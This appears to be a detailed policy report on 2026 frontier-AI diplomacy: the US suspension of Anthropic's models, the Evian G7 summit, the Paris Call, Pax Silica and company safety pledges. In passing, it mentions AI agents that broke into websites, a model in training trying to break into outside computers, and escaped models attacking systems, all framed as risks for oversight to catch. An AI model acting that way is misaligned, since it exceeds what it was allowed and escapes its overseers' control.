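France invited the AI executives to Evian before a crisis arose. On 12 June 2026, Constantin (2026) reported in *AI rivals Altman, Amodei, Hassabis head to G7 summit* that the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind would attend. An OpenAI representative said the company planned to talk about AI in general terms, according to The News International's *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google leaders to meet at G7 summit* (2026). Both stories appeared early in the morning, Washington time.

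The same day, US commerce secretary Howard Lutnick ordered Anthropic to suspend all foreign nationals' access to its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models (RUSI, *Gatekeeping the Frontier*). The order even covered Anthropic's own foreign employees (Sobhan, 2026, *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*). Anthropic replied that it could not block only foreigners at short notice, so it switched both models off for everyone, according to the law firm Mayer Brown (2026).

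Washington had restricted exports of AI chips for years, but The Next Web's *G7 leaders weigh a ‘trusted partners’ route to America’s top AI models* describes this as probably the first export control on particular models. A bank in Frankfurt keeps the chips it has bought when the rules change, but it can lose access overnight to a model that runs on an American company's computers.

The stated reason was national security. Mythos is good at finding flaws in software, which helps defenders repair their systems and attackers break into them. Anthropic later found that the technique behind the shutdown was not unique to Fable 5, according to the German Marshall Fund's *Frontier AI and Cybersecurity*. Anthropic had an interest in that finding, but if it is right, the order denied allies a useful model without keeping the technique from anyone else.

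At the summit's opening dinner, several delegates raised with the Americans, mainly Lutnick, a possible exemption that would let a limited number of "trusted partners" regain access to the leading US models. One diplomat told Reuters that the partners could be countries or companies, according to The Straits Times' *G7 leaders discuss 'trusted partners' access for cutting-edge US AI models*.

If Washington trusted Germany as a country, the German government could decide which of its banks and hospitals used the models, and losing that status would be a diplomatic event. If Washington instead approved companies individually, it would make every decision itself. A German bank might get access while the German cybersecurity agency did not, and the German government would have little to negotiate about.

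### Who asked for what at the lunch

The leaders discussed AI over a working lunch on 17 June, the last day of the summit. Trump brought the treasury secretary, the secretary of state and Lutnick, according to Axios' *Trump and AI CEOs discuss global AI rules* (2026). Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic attended, along with executives from Meta, Salesforce, France's Mistral AI and Canada's Cohere. According to Bitter's *The Sovereignty-Cooperation Paradox Shaping the Digital Future of the G7* (2026), this was the first time that heads of the leading AI companies had joined a working session with G7 leaders. Bitter adds that every G7 country was represented by at least one company, and reads this as a sign that members other than the US did not want to depend on American developers.

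The lunch was closed to the press, and reports differ on what the executives requested. Most trace back to a CNBC story based on anonymous sources. According to CNBC, as relayed in *Anthropic and Google DeepMind called for a US-led AI coalition* (Constantin, 2026), Amodei and Hassabis proposed a US-led coalition, while Altman proposed an international forum on testing.

PYMNTS's *Leading AI Execs Call for U.S.-led Coalition to Set AI Rules* (2026) instead opens by attributing the call for a US-led coalition to all three executives. But it also quotes Altman, from an OpenAI briefing, asking for a forum that "establishes globally accepted standards for testing", and an Associated Press story in Newsday (2026) says he called for an "international forum". CNBC's version is therefore better. The evidence for Altman's proposal is also stronger than for the other two, because OpenAI put his words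 on the record and the other two companies did not immediately comment.

Amodei's proposed coalition would control who gets the technology. He wanted countries to cooperate on "structured access" to frontier models, meaning rules on who may use them and how, and on trade in chips and critical components that would exclude China. He also named cyberattacks, bioterrorism and intelligence as subjects for cooperation, according to The Indian Express' *AI industry leaders at G7 Summit call for US-led coalition*. Altman's forum would instead set tests, publish expert analysis of what models can do and give governments a place to cooperate.

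OpenAI's head of global affairs, Chris Lehane, later told reporters that "democratic countries" would run the forum and that the United States would lead it. According to Axios, he also said that common standards could help secure continued access to frontier models. In his version, countries that accepted the standards could expect to keep their access. That access would be an excludable benefit, meaning one that members receive and outsiders can be denied, and the United States would grant it.

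American leadership also suited the companies. Anthropic was negotiating with the Trump administration to get its models back online, so Amodei had a reason to ask for something Washington might like. He also urged the leaders to resist the temptation to divide, according to a *Financial Times* account relayed in Kyunghyang Shinmun's *앤트로픽 CEO “AI로 분열 안 돼”…G7서 AI 수출통제 쟁점*. The Korean newspaper took this as indirect criticism of the order.

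Canada's prime minister, Mark Carney, reportedly agreed that the United States could lead a coalition, though his office did not respond to questions, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic and Google DeepMind CEOs push for US-led global AI coalition*. In November, Carney's government signed the Paris Call, which the United States did not sign.

### What the leaders agreed

The G7 leaders unanimously adopted nine statements at Evian, none of them mainly about frontier AI. The G7's *Leaders' Statement for a More Balanced, Durable and Resilient Growth* (2026) has one paragraph on the subject, between a passage on international financial institutions and a sentence about quantum technology.

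In that paragraph, the leaders ask finance ministers and central bank governors to "further discuss" AI's opportunities and risks, including those for the financial sector, with supervisors and technology companies. They also ask the ministers to consider AI's effects on productivity and jobs. The leaders ask the G7 cyber expert group, which advises finance ministries and central banks on attacks against the financial system, to share more information and identify best practices "as appropriate". They also encourage cybersecurity agencies to talk more within existing G7 groups.

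The paragraph sets no deadline and creates no new body. It does not mention trusted partners, a US-led coalition or common tests for frontier models. *G7 leaders vow closer ties on AI*, a Reuters story in The Straits Times, calls it a pledge of closer coordination. That description is fair, but the coordination is mostly about banks.

At Evian, the leaders agreed to "impartial evaluations" and common standards for assessing AI models as part of their call on protecting children online. According to the G7 text, the evaluations are meant to measure the "impact on minors' safety", not whether a model can help someone build a weapon. Bitter writes that the agreement was unanimous, and it would have been a real advance if it had covered such dangers. The call on minors is firmer than the frontier AI paragraph in one respect, because the leaders asked their ministers to meet regularly and assess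 progress by the end of the year.

Macron described a more ambitious result at his closing press conference (Macron, 2026, *Press conference by M. Emmanuel Macron, President of the Republic*, transcript). He said democracies would build a "platform for discussion and cooperation" over the coming months to set common standards and share information on security. Ministers would finalise the work in September, and some leaders would meet too. "This is exactly what we have agreed upon", he said.

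No published G7 text records that agreement. Macron also said that the leaders had reached no conclusion on how to handle the most advanced models, according to Kyunghyang Shinmun. The two remarks are compatible if the leaders agreed to keep talking and left the substance open. In effect, Macron gave a spoken chair's summary. The other governments had not put their names to the platform, so they could later describe it differently or forget about it.

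### What became of the trusted partners

Macron expected wider access to American models within weeks. According to a Reuters story in Japan Today, he argued that the United States needed it too, because nobody would buy American AI that might be shut off at any moment.

He was right about the timing. On 26 June Lutnick sent Anthropic a second letter, which exempted "certain trusted partners" from the licence requirement for Mythos 5 but kept it for everyone else. The partners were more than 100 companies and institutions, including several Fortune 500 firms, according to Outlook Business' *US Relaxes Export Restrictions on Anthropic's AI Amid Security Safeguards*. Washington had chosen to exempt a list of organisations and had written the list itself.

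The list mattered for four days, until the Commerce Department lifted the restrictions on both models on 30 June and exemptions became unnecessary. Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026) argues that such volatility undercuts global AI governance. The volatility also makes access a poor reward for joining a coalition, because a government will not give up much for a benefit that one official can cancel by letter and restore the same way less than three weeks later.

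The practice of choosing trusted users continued. The Commerce Department kept the power to withdraw access again, according to an Axios article reprinted in Ya Libnan's *Trump puts allies on notice* (2026). Anthropic and the administration continued Project Glasswing, under which the company had promised Mythos to 150 more organisations in over 15 countries. OpenAI released GPT-5.6 in stages because of government concerns.

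Allies then pursued access separately. The European Commission was negotiating with Anthropic to join Glasswing, and an EU delegation was in the United States to plan a technology dialogue that would cover frontier models. Commission spokesperson Thomas Regnier said EU legislation was "not up for negotiation". Britain lobbied for its own testing institute in the autumn. The allies had raised the idea together at Evian but ended up in bilateral talks, where each had less bargaining power than the group would have had.

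### From Evian to Paris

The September meeting that Macron announced would have been an extra one, because the French G7 presidency's *Conférence de presse Présidence française du G7* lists no digital meeting after 29 May. The digital ministers' online meeting of 20 October, which led to a chair's statement, may have been the September meeting, delayed.

Macron's own meeting followed on 9 November. According to the Élysée communiqué in ABC Color, it continued the contacts that political leaders and AI companies had at Evian. Altman, Amodei, Arthur Mensch of Mistral AI and the US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, all took part again.

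The group of governments had changed more. The communiqué does not list the leaders of Germany or Italy, or of any of the five partner countries that had worked with the G7 at Evian (Brazil, Egypt, India, Kenya and South Korea). Five other countries, including Bahrain and Norway, were new. The United Nations and the OECD sent representatives, and about fifty people took part in Paris or online, according to a Macron post quoted in NDTV's *Emmanuel Macron Warns Of AI Risks, Seeks Stronger Safety Measures* (2026).

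The subject had also shifted. In June the urgent question was who could use American models. In November Macron's three priorities were independent evaluation, warnings about serious incidents, and the responsibilities of developers. The first two retained the idea of common standards, which he had mentioned at Evian. Access for allies was no longer a priority, perhaps because the ban was over or because France could not offer it without Washington. The news that OpenAI's agents had broken into websites had also made accidents a more pressing concern than in June.

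Once Macron left the G7 format, he no longer needed unanimity. His government had seen the effect of that requirement on 29 May, when American reservations weakened a passage on data centres and sustainability in the digital ministers' statement, as Agence Europe's *G7 agrees to protect minors online* reports. But leaving the format also meant that the United States could stay out.

Evian and Paris were 145 days apart, slightly less than the time between the Hiroshima mandate and the code. Japan got a text that all seven members had adopted, while France got signatures from developers and, according to the Canadian government's list, two of the seven members. Which result is worth more depends on whether the companies keep their commitments.

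### What the host decides

Summit hosts can prepare for a triggering event, even though they cannot choose when it happens. The spread of ChatGPT before Hiroshima and the Anthropic order before Evian both made dependence on a few American companies obvious to people who had not thought much about AI. ChatGPT had been spreading for six months by the Hiroshima summit, so officials had some time to prepare a mandate. The Anthropic order came three days before Evian. Luckily, France had already invited the right executives to lunch, but that was hardly enough time for seven governments to negotiate a text.

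A very recent event can also narrow the discussion. The leaders at Evian had good reason to ask when Washington would let foreigners use the models again. Washington could answer that quickly, and once it did, some of the pressure for a broader agreement went away. No single decision could have resolved the slower worry about ChatGPT at Hiroshima.

Who is invited to a meeting affects what it can agree on. France included China in the G7's work on global economic imbalances, holding a videoconference on 11 June with China, the G7 members and their partners. According to Macron, it was the first of its kind in more than twenty years. For AI, he spoke of a platform for democracies, and one of his aims was to keep frontier models away from authoritarian regimes. China could hardly help design that platform. Its absence makes agreement easier but leaves some of the world's most capable developers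 outside the arrangement.

The host must also decide when to involve companies. Japan brought them in only after governments had a text, while France brought them in before there was a draft. France's approach gave leaders direct access to people who knew the models, and it let Altman make the unusual plea, "Do not cede your responsibilities to AI labs like mine." But with no government draft, the proposals that made the news were the companies' own. If governments have a text first, they can ask companies what is wrong with it and are less likely to end up choosing between the companies' ideas.

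Leaving difficult points for later often makes sense, provided that someone is assigned to settle them. The Hiroshima mandate named the responsible ministers, the working group, those who would help them, and a deadline of the end of the year. The frontier AI paragraph from Evian at least names people who meet regularly. France had already planned meetings of the finance ministers and central bankers for the end of August and for October. They could follow up on the risks to banks, but a finance ministry is not the right body to test whether a model might escape human control.

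### How convening fails

A summit statement can also fail less visibly, when nobody is responsible for carrying it out. Without any government rejecting it or withdrawing from it, officials turn to other work, and a year later the next summit may repeat the sentence. Macron's platform could have failed this way after September. It survived mainly because he called another meeting himself, which is a fragile basis for cooperation. The 9 November communiqué gives no timetable for carrying out the Paris commitments, according to Libnanews' *International security of the AI* (2026), so the same problem has returned.

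Coalitions also commonly fail when the host changes. The Kananaskis summit of June 2025, held between Italy's work on the Hiroshima code and the French summit, is a useful check on how much depends on the presidency. Canada concentrated on getting businesses and public services to use AI. Its new AI minister, Evan Solomon, had said shortly beforehand that the government would put less emphasis on regulation. The leaders adopted a statement on AI and prosperity that contained almost nothing on restraining frontier models.

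Counting commitments would hide this. Digital commitments made up 47 percent of all commitments in the Kananaskis declarations, a record share according to Bitter, and the share fell at Evian. But many of the Kananaskis commitments were about spreading the use of AI rather than overseeing it.

The host's preferences were only part of the cause. War between Israel and Iran took up much of the Kananaskis summit, and Trump left a day early. His administration had also replaced one that favored the Hiroshima approach. Even a Canadian government that wanted a frontier AI declaration might have failed to get one.

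Work on the Hiroshima code continued even though leaders neglected it at the 2025 summit in Canada. The OECD had taken over the reporting framework, and its permanent staff kept the work going by collecting companies' answers that year while the G7 presidency had other priorities. On 29 May 2026 the G7's digital ministers reaffirmed their support for both the process and the framework, according to CADE's *G7 ministers back AI openness, synthetic content detection, and child online safety*.

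The Paris Call will face the same test almost immediately. In 2027 the G7 presidency passes to the United States, which did not sign the Call, and Macron leaves office that May. Britain has offered another route through the G20, a larger group that includes China, India and Brazil. Britain will hold the G20 presidency, and its government intends to put AI near the top of the agenda. That would bring in many of the countries missing from the Paris Call, along with several that could block a common text.

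## Winning governments: who signs, who attends without signing, and why

Governments could sign three texts on advanced AI in the autumn of 2026. Twenty countries brought the first, the Call for Control of Frontier AI Models, to the UN General Assembly, and it was published on 21 September. The Paris Call followed on 9 November and the San Francisco Declaration on 15 November. No government signed all three at first, and the G7 members were split among them.

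### The three lists

The signatories of the Call for Control want companies to accept mandatory testing before release, by evaluators with enough access to judge the risks. The Paris Call, which companies also signed, addresses many of the same issues. The San Francisco Declaration is mainly about supply chains. Its signatories plan working groups on five subjects, from innovation policy to "SI security and resilience" (SI stands for "super intelligence", the Trump administration's name for AI). The lists of signatories show which partners each government was ready to join, but they don't describe two hostile camps, because a government could sign both the San Francisco Declaration and the Paris Call without contradicting itself.

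The September names below come from the President of the Republic of Finland's *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026), the Paris names from the Prime Minister of Canada's list, and the San Francisco names from a US State Department release reproduced in Tulsa Today's *Secure Foundations* (2026).

| Government | Call for Control, 21 September | Paris Call, 9 November | San Francisco Declaration, 15 November |
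|---|---|---|---|
| Canada (G7) | Signed | Signed | – |
| France (G7) | – | Signed | – |
| Germany (G7) | Signed | – | Expected later |
| Italy (G7) | – | – | – |
| Japan (G7) | – | Attended only | Signed |
| United Kingdom (G7) | – | Attended; signature doubtful | Signed |
| United States (G7) | – | Attended only | Signed |
| European Commission | Signed | – | Expected later |
| Netherlands | Signed | Signed | Expected later |
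| Bahrain, Finland, Norway | Signed | Signed | – |
| Australia, Singapore, United Arab Emirates | Signed | – | Signed |
| India, Israel, Qatar, South Korea | – | – | Signed |
| Sierra Leone | – | Attended; signature doubtful | – |
| Denmark, Estonia, Iceland, Ireland, Kazakhstan, Kenya, Latvia, Moldova, South Africa, Spain, Türkiye | Signed | – | – |
| **States on the list** | **20** | **6** | **10** |
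| **G7 states on the list** | **2** | **2** | **3** |

Press counts of the countries that signed the Call for Control differ by one. *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports 21 countries plus the Commission. The higher count probably includes Finland twice, because its president and prime minister both signed, although another government could have joined overnight.

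Five of the six Paris states had already signed the Call for Control. The exception was France, the host. Only five of the Call's twenty September signatories joined the Paris text in November, a poor rate for a text on the same subject seven weeks later. Germany, Spain and Kenya were among the fifteen missing.

The Paris and San Francisco lists had no state in common. Canada and France were on one, and Britain, Japan and the United States were on the other. Germany had signed only the September text, and Italy had signed none of the three.

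The groups are closer than they look, though. The San Francisco Declaration came out of Pax Silica, the US-led supply-chain initiative, and two Paris signatories, the Netherlands and Finland, also belong to it. The Netherlands joined in June 2026 with the EU, Germany and Greece, according to XYZ's *UE podpisała deklarację w sprawie przystąpienia do amerykańskiej inicjatywy Pax Silica*. ABC Color's *La alianza de EE.UU. para suministros de IA frente a China crece* (2026) counts Finland as a member. The *Financial Times* expected membership to reach 24 in June, so the ten governments that signed in San Francisco were probably less than half of the initiative's members.

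Jacob Helberg, the US under secretary of state who runs Pax Silica, expected Germany, Sweden, the Netherlands and the European Commission to sign the following week, according to a *Financial Times* report relayed by Anews. The table does not count them because this was a forecast by an official with an interest in showing that his group was growing. If the Netherlands did sign, it would be the first state on all three lists.

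### The guests who did not sign in Paris

Of the eight foreign leaders at Macron's meeting, five signed. Those from Britain, Japan and Sierra Leone are missing from the Canadian list.

All five governments that signed in Paris had signed a similar public statement, the Call for Control, in September, and none of the other three had. Eight cases are not many, but they suggest that the meeting itself changed few minds.

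There was little time to persuade other governments. Minoru Kihara, Japan's chief cabinet secretary, said that France's notice arrived only in the second half of the week before the Monday meeting, according to Jiji Press. A foreign ministry that has to consult lawyers, the digital ministry and perhaps its own AI companies would struggle to clear a new text in that time, though governments that had just approved the Call for Control had a head start.

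**Japan** did not sign. Kihara said it had decided not to, as the Egyptian news site El Balad also reports, and a government is the best authority on whether it signed. Global News and Government.nl may have counted Japan as a signatory because of when their lists were compiled.

The Canadian page went up at 13:40 on 9 November and changed at 19:28. The Dutch list has three more governments than the current Canadian one, but it lacks the civil society groups and one company, Sakana AI of Tokyo. This suggests but doesn't prove that both were based on an early version drawn from the guest list. If so, Britain and Sierra Leone were on the Dutch list by mistake too.

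Prime Minister Sanae Takaichi gave her reasons in a post that ASCII.jp reproduces. She shared the goal of making frontier AI safe but thought there were various ways to reach it, including different approaches to oversight. She called the Hiroshima AI Process a common foundation for AI governance, promised to urge other countries to use it, and said Japan wanted to host an AI summit soon. A government with its own process and summit to promote has less reason to adopt a French text at a few days' notice, although Takaichi did not put it that way.

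She may also have had a domestic reason to attend. Jiji notes that she was being criticized for missing a G7 leaders' video conference on the evening of 2 October. Macron's meeting began at 10 p.m. Tokyo time.

British Prime Minister Andy Burnham joined remotely. He offered the expertise of Britain's AI Security Institute and mentioned his plans for the G20, according to Libnanews. Its summary of the official British account does not mention a signature or a reason for withholding one.

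Two motives seem plausible. Stanciuc reports that Burnham said in September he wanted to broker a global AI agreement through the G20, and he might have preferred not to arrive with a text that neither Washington nor Beijing had accepted. Britain had also regained early access to American models only the month before and may not have wanted to risk losing it. No British minister has confirmed either motive.

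Sierra Leone's government does not seem to have explained its position. The EU, by contrast, had no official representative on the list of participants, according to the Emirati newspaper Al Bayan. Commission President Ursula von der Leyen had signed the Call for Control, so opposition in principle is unlikely. Three EU members, Finland, France and the Netherlands, signed in Paris without the EU. The EU's AI Act already sets binding rules for general-purpose models, which may have made another voluntary text less urgent, but that is a guess.

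### Why the United States stayed out

US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent joined the Paris meeting by video, according to an agency report on cash.ch. The clearest account of why the US did not sign with its allies concerns an earlier French proposal.

France wanted a high-level G7 group to test advanced models and share information about risks and incidents. Its digital minister, Anne Le Hénanff, told the French Senate that she had held ministerial meetings in September and October to get the other members' commitment, so the September meeting Macron announced at Evian did take place. According to UA.News' *US rejects France’s G7 advanced AI safety initiative* (2026), relaying Politico Europe, she said Washington would not join the other six in a statement and had asked them to wait for the results of its own assessment. France was left with the chair's statement of 20 October, which presents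 the group only as an option.

An anonymous White House official, speaking to Politico, called the proposal vaguely defined and said the administration feared unnecessary bureaucracy. The official also pointed to Trump's Super Intelligence Force, implying that this national programme made an international one unnecessary. The Force is supposed to bring government and industry together to speed up innovation and deploy models safely.

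These objections are about method, and some are reasonable. A working group with no agreed tests, staff or secure computers could spend a year writing its terms of reference. But the same administration was setting up five working groups with its Pax Silica partners, so fear of bureaucracy cannot be the whole explanation. Control is a more likely one, because Washington convenes Pax Silica and chose its subject, whereas the French group would have examined mostly American models.

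Le Hénanff's phrase about "the other six" also suggests that Japan and Britain might have accepted a joint G7 statement. If so, they objected less to shared testing than to the Paris text or to signing without the United States. This rests on one minister's account, and she had a reason to make Washington look isolated.

### The refusals of 2025

The United States and Britain declined to sign the declaration at the AI Action Summit in Paris in February 2025. Aktuálně.cz counts 61 signatories, including China, India, Germany and France, while other reports count 58.

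Vice President JD Vance explained the American refusal from the stage. He warned against rules that would hold back AI and against efforts to moderate content, which he saw as ideological interference in how AI works. He also said that the United States wanted partnerships with everyone in the room. It followed through ten months later with Pax Silica, but on its own terms.

Britain's explanation was almost the opposite of Vance's concern that governments were about to do too much. A government spokesperson said that the statement lacked practical clarity on global governance and did not deal sufficiently with the harder questions of national security.

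A convener could meet Britain's objection by writing a more specific text about security, but such a text would only have strengthened Vance's objection. The Paris Call is largely such a text, since it covers cyberattacks, weapons and loss of control, yet Britain was still missing from the Canadian list in November 2026. Britain's reasons must have changed, or the reason it gave in 2025 was never the main one.

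The United States has not always refused to sign, however. At Bletchley in 2023, the Biden administration signed a declaration alongside the EU and China, whose vice-minister Wu Zhaohui told the summit that Beijing was ready to cooperate more on AI safety, according to *La Chine a accepté de travailler avec les États-Unis*. The declaration mostly committed governments to study the risks together and build policies to reduce them. It is hard to know how much of the later change in the American position came from a new president and how much from more demanding texts.

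### What the signatories wanted

Most signatories gave only general reasons. Finland's president, Alexander Stubb, confirmed his country's support for the Paris Call and welcomed the presence of company leaders. Macron wrote that AI's rapid progress posed real risks to collective security and that governments had to act together.

Canada's motives are a little easier to see. In October, Prime Minister Mark Carney told reporters, "We are not waiting for the future of AI to be decided somewhere else". Global News also reports that his government announced a $1.6 billion investment in Cohere, the Canadian developer that signed the Paris Call. France has a similar interest in Mistral AI. Both countries have their own developer but depend on American companies for the strongest models. Common tests would give them some influence over those models and might help their own companies prove they are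 trustworthy.

Bahrain, Finland, the Netherlands and Norway probably signed partly because the Call places few burdens on them. They host none of the leading frontier developers, so they have little to restrain, and the most demanding promises fall on companies based elsewhere. The same is true of most of the states on the September list.

The reasons for joining Pax Silica, the American group, are more commercial. Before its founding meeting in December 2025, Japan signed a joint statement with the United States that called economic cooperation an indispensable part of their alliance. In the statement, published by Japan's foreign ministry, Japan supports Pax Silica as a way to advance prosperity, technology and economic security together. Erez Askal, head of Israel's national AI directorate, spoke of "Collaborative Sovereignty", meaning that countries protect their technological independence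 through alliances. He expected Israel to take a leading role in protecting computing and energy infrastructure, according to Israel National News' *Israel signs landmark US-led agreement to protect critical AI technologies*.

The United Arab Emirates has avoided choosing. It signed the September call and the San Francisco Declaration, belongs to the Hiroshima Friends Group, and in November signed a declaration in Paris on protecting children from untested AI models, as The National, an Abu Dhabi newspaper, points out. Signing widely is sensible for a country that wants American technology and a say in any future rules, but it also means we can learn little from the UAE's signature on any one text.

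### How a group takes in new members

The simplest method is open endorsement, in which the organisers publish a finished text and any leader can add their name. The Call for Control and the Paris Call both work this way. It takes almost no effort, and a government that needs more time, as Japan said it did, can sign later without a new negotiation. But latecomers have to accept wording they did not help write, and someone has to keep the list accurate, which France, Canada and the Netherlands failed to do in the first 24 hours.

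Japan chose a looser arrangement, the Friends Group, for the Hiroshima AI Process. The group started with 49 countries and regions, NHK reported. It had 59 members in November 2025, according to Japan's Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications, and the ministry's *Outcome of the Second In-Person Meeting of the Hiroshima AI Process* (2026) reported 66 by the following March. In July 2026 a Japanese official put the figure at about 70 in a speech published by the foreign ministry.

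The group grew because joining is easy. Members support the "spirit" of the Hiroshima process and exchange information regularly, but they do not promise to regulate any developer. Their plan for 2026, summarised in the ministry's *「広島AIプロセス・フレンズグループ アクションプラン2026」の概要*, is a list of voluntary activities. Thailand's foreign ministry is helping with workshops on the OECD's AI principles and the Hiroshima reporting framework. Singapore's media development authority is working with the Japanese ministry and a preparatory school to compare the framework with national rules.

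Many governments in the Friends Group have no AI security institute and few specialists, so a workshop on how to read a developer's safety report may be more useful to them than a seat at a summit. The group spreads knowledge of a common set of rules, but it cannot determine whether a particular model is dangerous.

Pax Silica is closer to a club, and Washington appears to decide whom to admit. Australia, Israel, Japan, Singapore and South Korea joined the United States in signing its founding declaration, and later members signed as they joined. In June 2026, a wider, looser group of 35 signatories, some of them from industry, backed a joint statement on the opportunities of AI. They declared support for regulation that encourages innovation and for cooperation on energy, minerals and chips, according to a Japanese translation published by Japan's foreign ministry.

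Unlike an agreement that any government can endorse, a club can reserve its benefits for members and keep out governments that might leak secrets. However, the governments left out resent it, and members may hesitate to criticise the country that controls admission.

### Many members or the right ones

So far no convener has combined a demanding text on oversight, a large membership and the states where companies build the leading models. Bletchley included the United States and China, but its text called for little beyond joint study. The Friends Group has the most members, but its text calls for even less. Twenty states backed mandatory testing in September, but Stanciuc notes that they did not include the United States, China, Britain, France, Japan or India. The San Francisco Declaration includes the most important state for frontier AI, but it covers a subject other than oversight.

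Whether a coalition should first seek many members or the frontier AI states depends on its task. For an incident warning system, each new member is useful, because an escaped model can attack a computer in any country. For testing before release, twenty more signatures from states without developers add much less than one from the United States. American companies signed in Paris, but that only partly makes up for their government's absence, so BetaKit was right to question how effective the Call can be without the two leading AI countries.

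The day after the San Francisco signing, Mao Ning objected to closed groupings and to dividing countries along ideological lines, VOA reports. This is fairly consistent with China's position at Bletchley, where Wu argued that countries of every size have an equal right to develop and use AI. The position also suits China because it promotes its own World AI Cooperation Organisation.

China's criticism applies more to Pax Silica than to the Paris Call, which any government can ask to join. Macron had spoken in June of a platform for democracies, but his first six signatories included Bahrain, a monarchy whose king holds most of the power, so he evidently did not apply that criterion strictly. Letting governments join later does not fully answer the criticism, though, because they have no say in the original text and the first members may already have chosen the tests and technical standards.

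Supporters of small groups reply that such groups can start sooner. Helberg made this case for Pax Silica, saying Washington created it because it needed something more agile than the G7 or G20. He added that no existing group was designed to manage the AI economy. France's experience supports his argument, although its aim was quite different. Two months of talks among seven governments produced no joint statement, and then six governments signed a text within days of the invitations.

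That comparison makes the small group look somewhat better than it should. The Paris text drew on the Call for Control and on years of earlier work, and France probably lost at least one signature, Japan's, by rushing. Starting sooner also matters most if other governments join later. Pax Silica may have quadrupled in half a year because the United States has chips, models and a large market to offer. The Paris signatories have less to offer the missing governments. France still wants them to join, and Le Hénanff intends to reopen the G7 talks in December, the last month of its presidency.

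## Bringing companies in as co-signatories

More companies than governments signed the Paris Call. The French presidency called it the first declaration to gather commitments from AI companies for a coordinated international response to the risks of advanced models, ABC Color reports. Companies had made joint promises before, at the Seoul summit in 2024 and at the White House six weeks before the Paris meeting. The Paris Call was probably new in having several heads of government and several company chiefs sign the same text.

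### What a company's signature is worth in law

Companies cannot join treaties, and a document signed by a chief executive and a president is rarely a contract. Before enforcing Anthropic's promises under the Paris Call as a contract, a court would have to decide to whom Anthropic owes them and what Norway gave in exchange. If Anthropic stopped letting outside experts test its models, Norway could complain but would have little basis for a lawsuit.

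A signature is also a public claim about how a company behaves. In the United States, the Federal Trade Commission can act against businesses that deceive consumers, including about voluntary schemes. In 2014 it settled with twelve companies that still claimed to belong to Safe Harbor, a voluntary framework for handling Europeans' personal data, after their certifications had lapsed.

EU consumer law has a rule that fits even better. A company misleads consumers if it advertises that it follows a code of conduct and then breaks a firm, verifiable commitment in it, as long as the breach is likely to affect what people buy. It is an open question whether a text like the Paris Call counts as such a code.

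Investors have a similar remedy under securities law if a company misleads them about something that would matter to a reasonable investor. Courts often dismiss these claims when the statement was vague. "We develop AI responsibly" is hard to prove false, but anyone can check whether a company set up a board committee by 31 January as promised. Company lawyers therefore have a reason to prefer vague wording, and a convener should expect them to ask for it.

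### The Seoul commitments, the White House accord and the Dumfries House Principles

The companies that made the Seoul pledges in May 2024 also agreed to publish safety frameworks on how they would measure and reduce risks, including misuse by "bad actors". They would take advice on their risk thresholds from trusted outsiders, including their home governments where appropriate, and publish the results before the Paris summit of February 2025, according to Mobile World Live's *AI leaders commit to safe AI development* (2024). Each company sets its own threshold, so even a reckless developer could keep the promise not to develop or deploy a model whose risks it could not reduce.

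President Trump and six executives signed the one-page White House accord of 29 September 2026, which commits companies that train and deploy frontier models to four layers of control. If a model in training tries to break into an outside computer, for example, the company's internal controls should detect the attempt. An internal team checks that the detection works, and an external auditor or evaluator checks it again. A committee of independent board members receives the reports and makes sure someone fixes the problem.

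Each company chooses its own auditor. The accord does not create a common auditor or specify a single testing method, as Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes, so two clean audits could mean different things. The signatories also agreed to meet regularly to develop standards and accepted that "over time, it may make sense to codify these steps", according to the text in Republic World's *‘Morally Binding’ But Voluntary*.

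LaCasse's *UK secures latest AI safety pledges from major frontier model developers* cites a Semafor report that the administration's AI task force and the developers agreed on deadlines in early December. The internal teams and the partnerships with outside evaluators are due by 31 December, and the internal controls and the independent committees by 31 January 2027. The order is slightly odd because the people who check the controls are due a month before the controls, though the large developers already have some controls. LaCasse calls the deadlines binding but adds that nobody knows what would happen to a company that missed one.

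King Charles III invited technology leaders to Dumfries House in Scotland in September 2026, and the Ditchley Foundation, a charity that promotes relations between Europe and the United States, drafted the ten Dumfries House Principles with them. The foundation published the principles on 4 December, when the king received the companies and Prime Minister Andy Burnham at Buckingham Palace, according to LBC's *Tech giants agree guiding principles for AI after roundtable with King*.

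ABC Color's *Carlos III reúne a líderes de la IA al publicarse diez principios* (2026) lists all ten. Several are hard to object to: AI is an essential engine of human progress, it should serve people and the environment, its benefits and burdens should be shared fairly, and it should widen access to education and fulfilling work. The principles apply in the physical world as well as online. Individuals, companies and states that hold power over AI are accountable for it, and AI should be safe, honest and transparent by design. The remaining two are more specific. Developers must rigorously test capabilities that could cause grave or irreversible harm, and humans must stay responsible for decisions such as killing, convicting, or denying someone medical care.

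The document is not meant to prescribe a system of regulation. LaCasse says it is unclear whether the document is binding, but a list of values drafted by a charity almost certainly binds nobody in law. So many rivals may have agreed to it because of its host. Andrew Rogoyski of the Surrey Institute for People-Centred AI told the Associated Press that people like coming to Buckingham Palace and that Britain has an independent voice because it is not one of the two leading AI powers (WSOC-TV, *King Charles III and tech leaders unveil principles*). A king also has no power to regulate his guests, which must make the invitation easier to accept.

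### Who signed what

In the table, the Seoul names come from the UK government and the White House names from Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord*. The Paris names come from the Canadian prime minister's office, as reproduced in Haber's *Yapay zeka güvenliği için ülkeler ve teknoloji devleri güçlerini birleştirdi* (2026). For Dumfries House, LaCasse relays five names from the BBC as examples, so a dash in that column does not prove a company stayed out.

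| Company | Main business | Seoul, May 2024 | White House, 29 September 2026 | Paris Call, 9 November 2026 | Dumfries House, 4 December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, OpenAI (US) | Frontier models | Signed | Signed | Signed | Signed |
| Google (US) | Frontier models, search, cloud | Signed | Signed | – | Signed |
| Microsoft (US) | Software, cloud, some models | Signed | Attended only | Signed | Signed |
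| Meta, xAI (US) | Frontier models | Signed | Signed | – | – |
| Nvidia (US) | Chips, some models | Joined later | Signed | – | Signed |
| Mistral AI (France), Cohere (Canada) | Language models | Signed | – | Signed | – |
| Black Forest Labs (Germany) | Image models | – | – | Signed | – |
| Domyn (Italy) | Language models for regulated industries | – | – | Signed | – |
| Sakana AI (Japan) | AI research and models | – | – | Signed | – |
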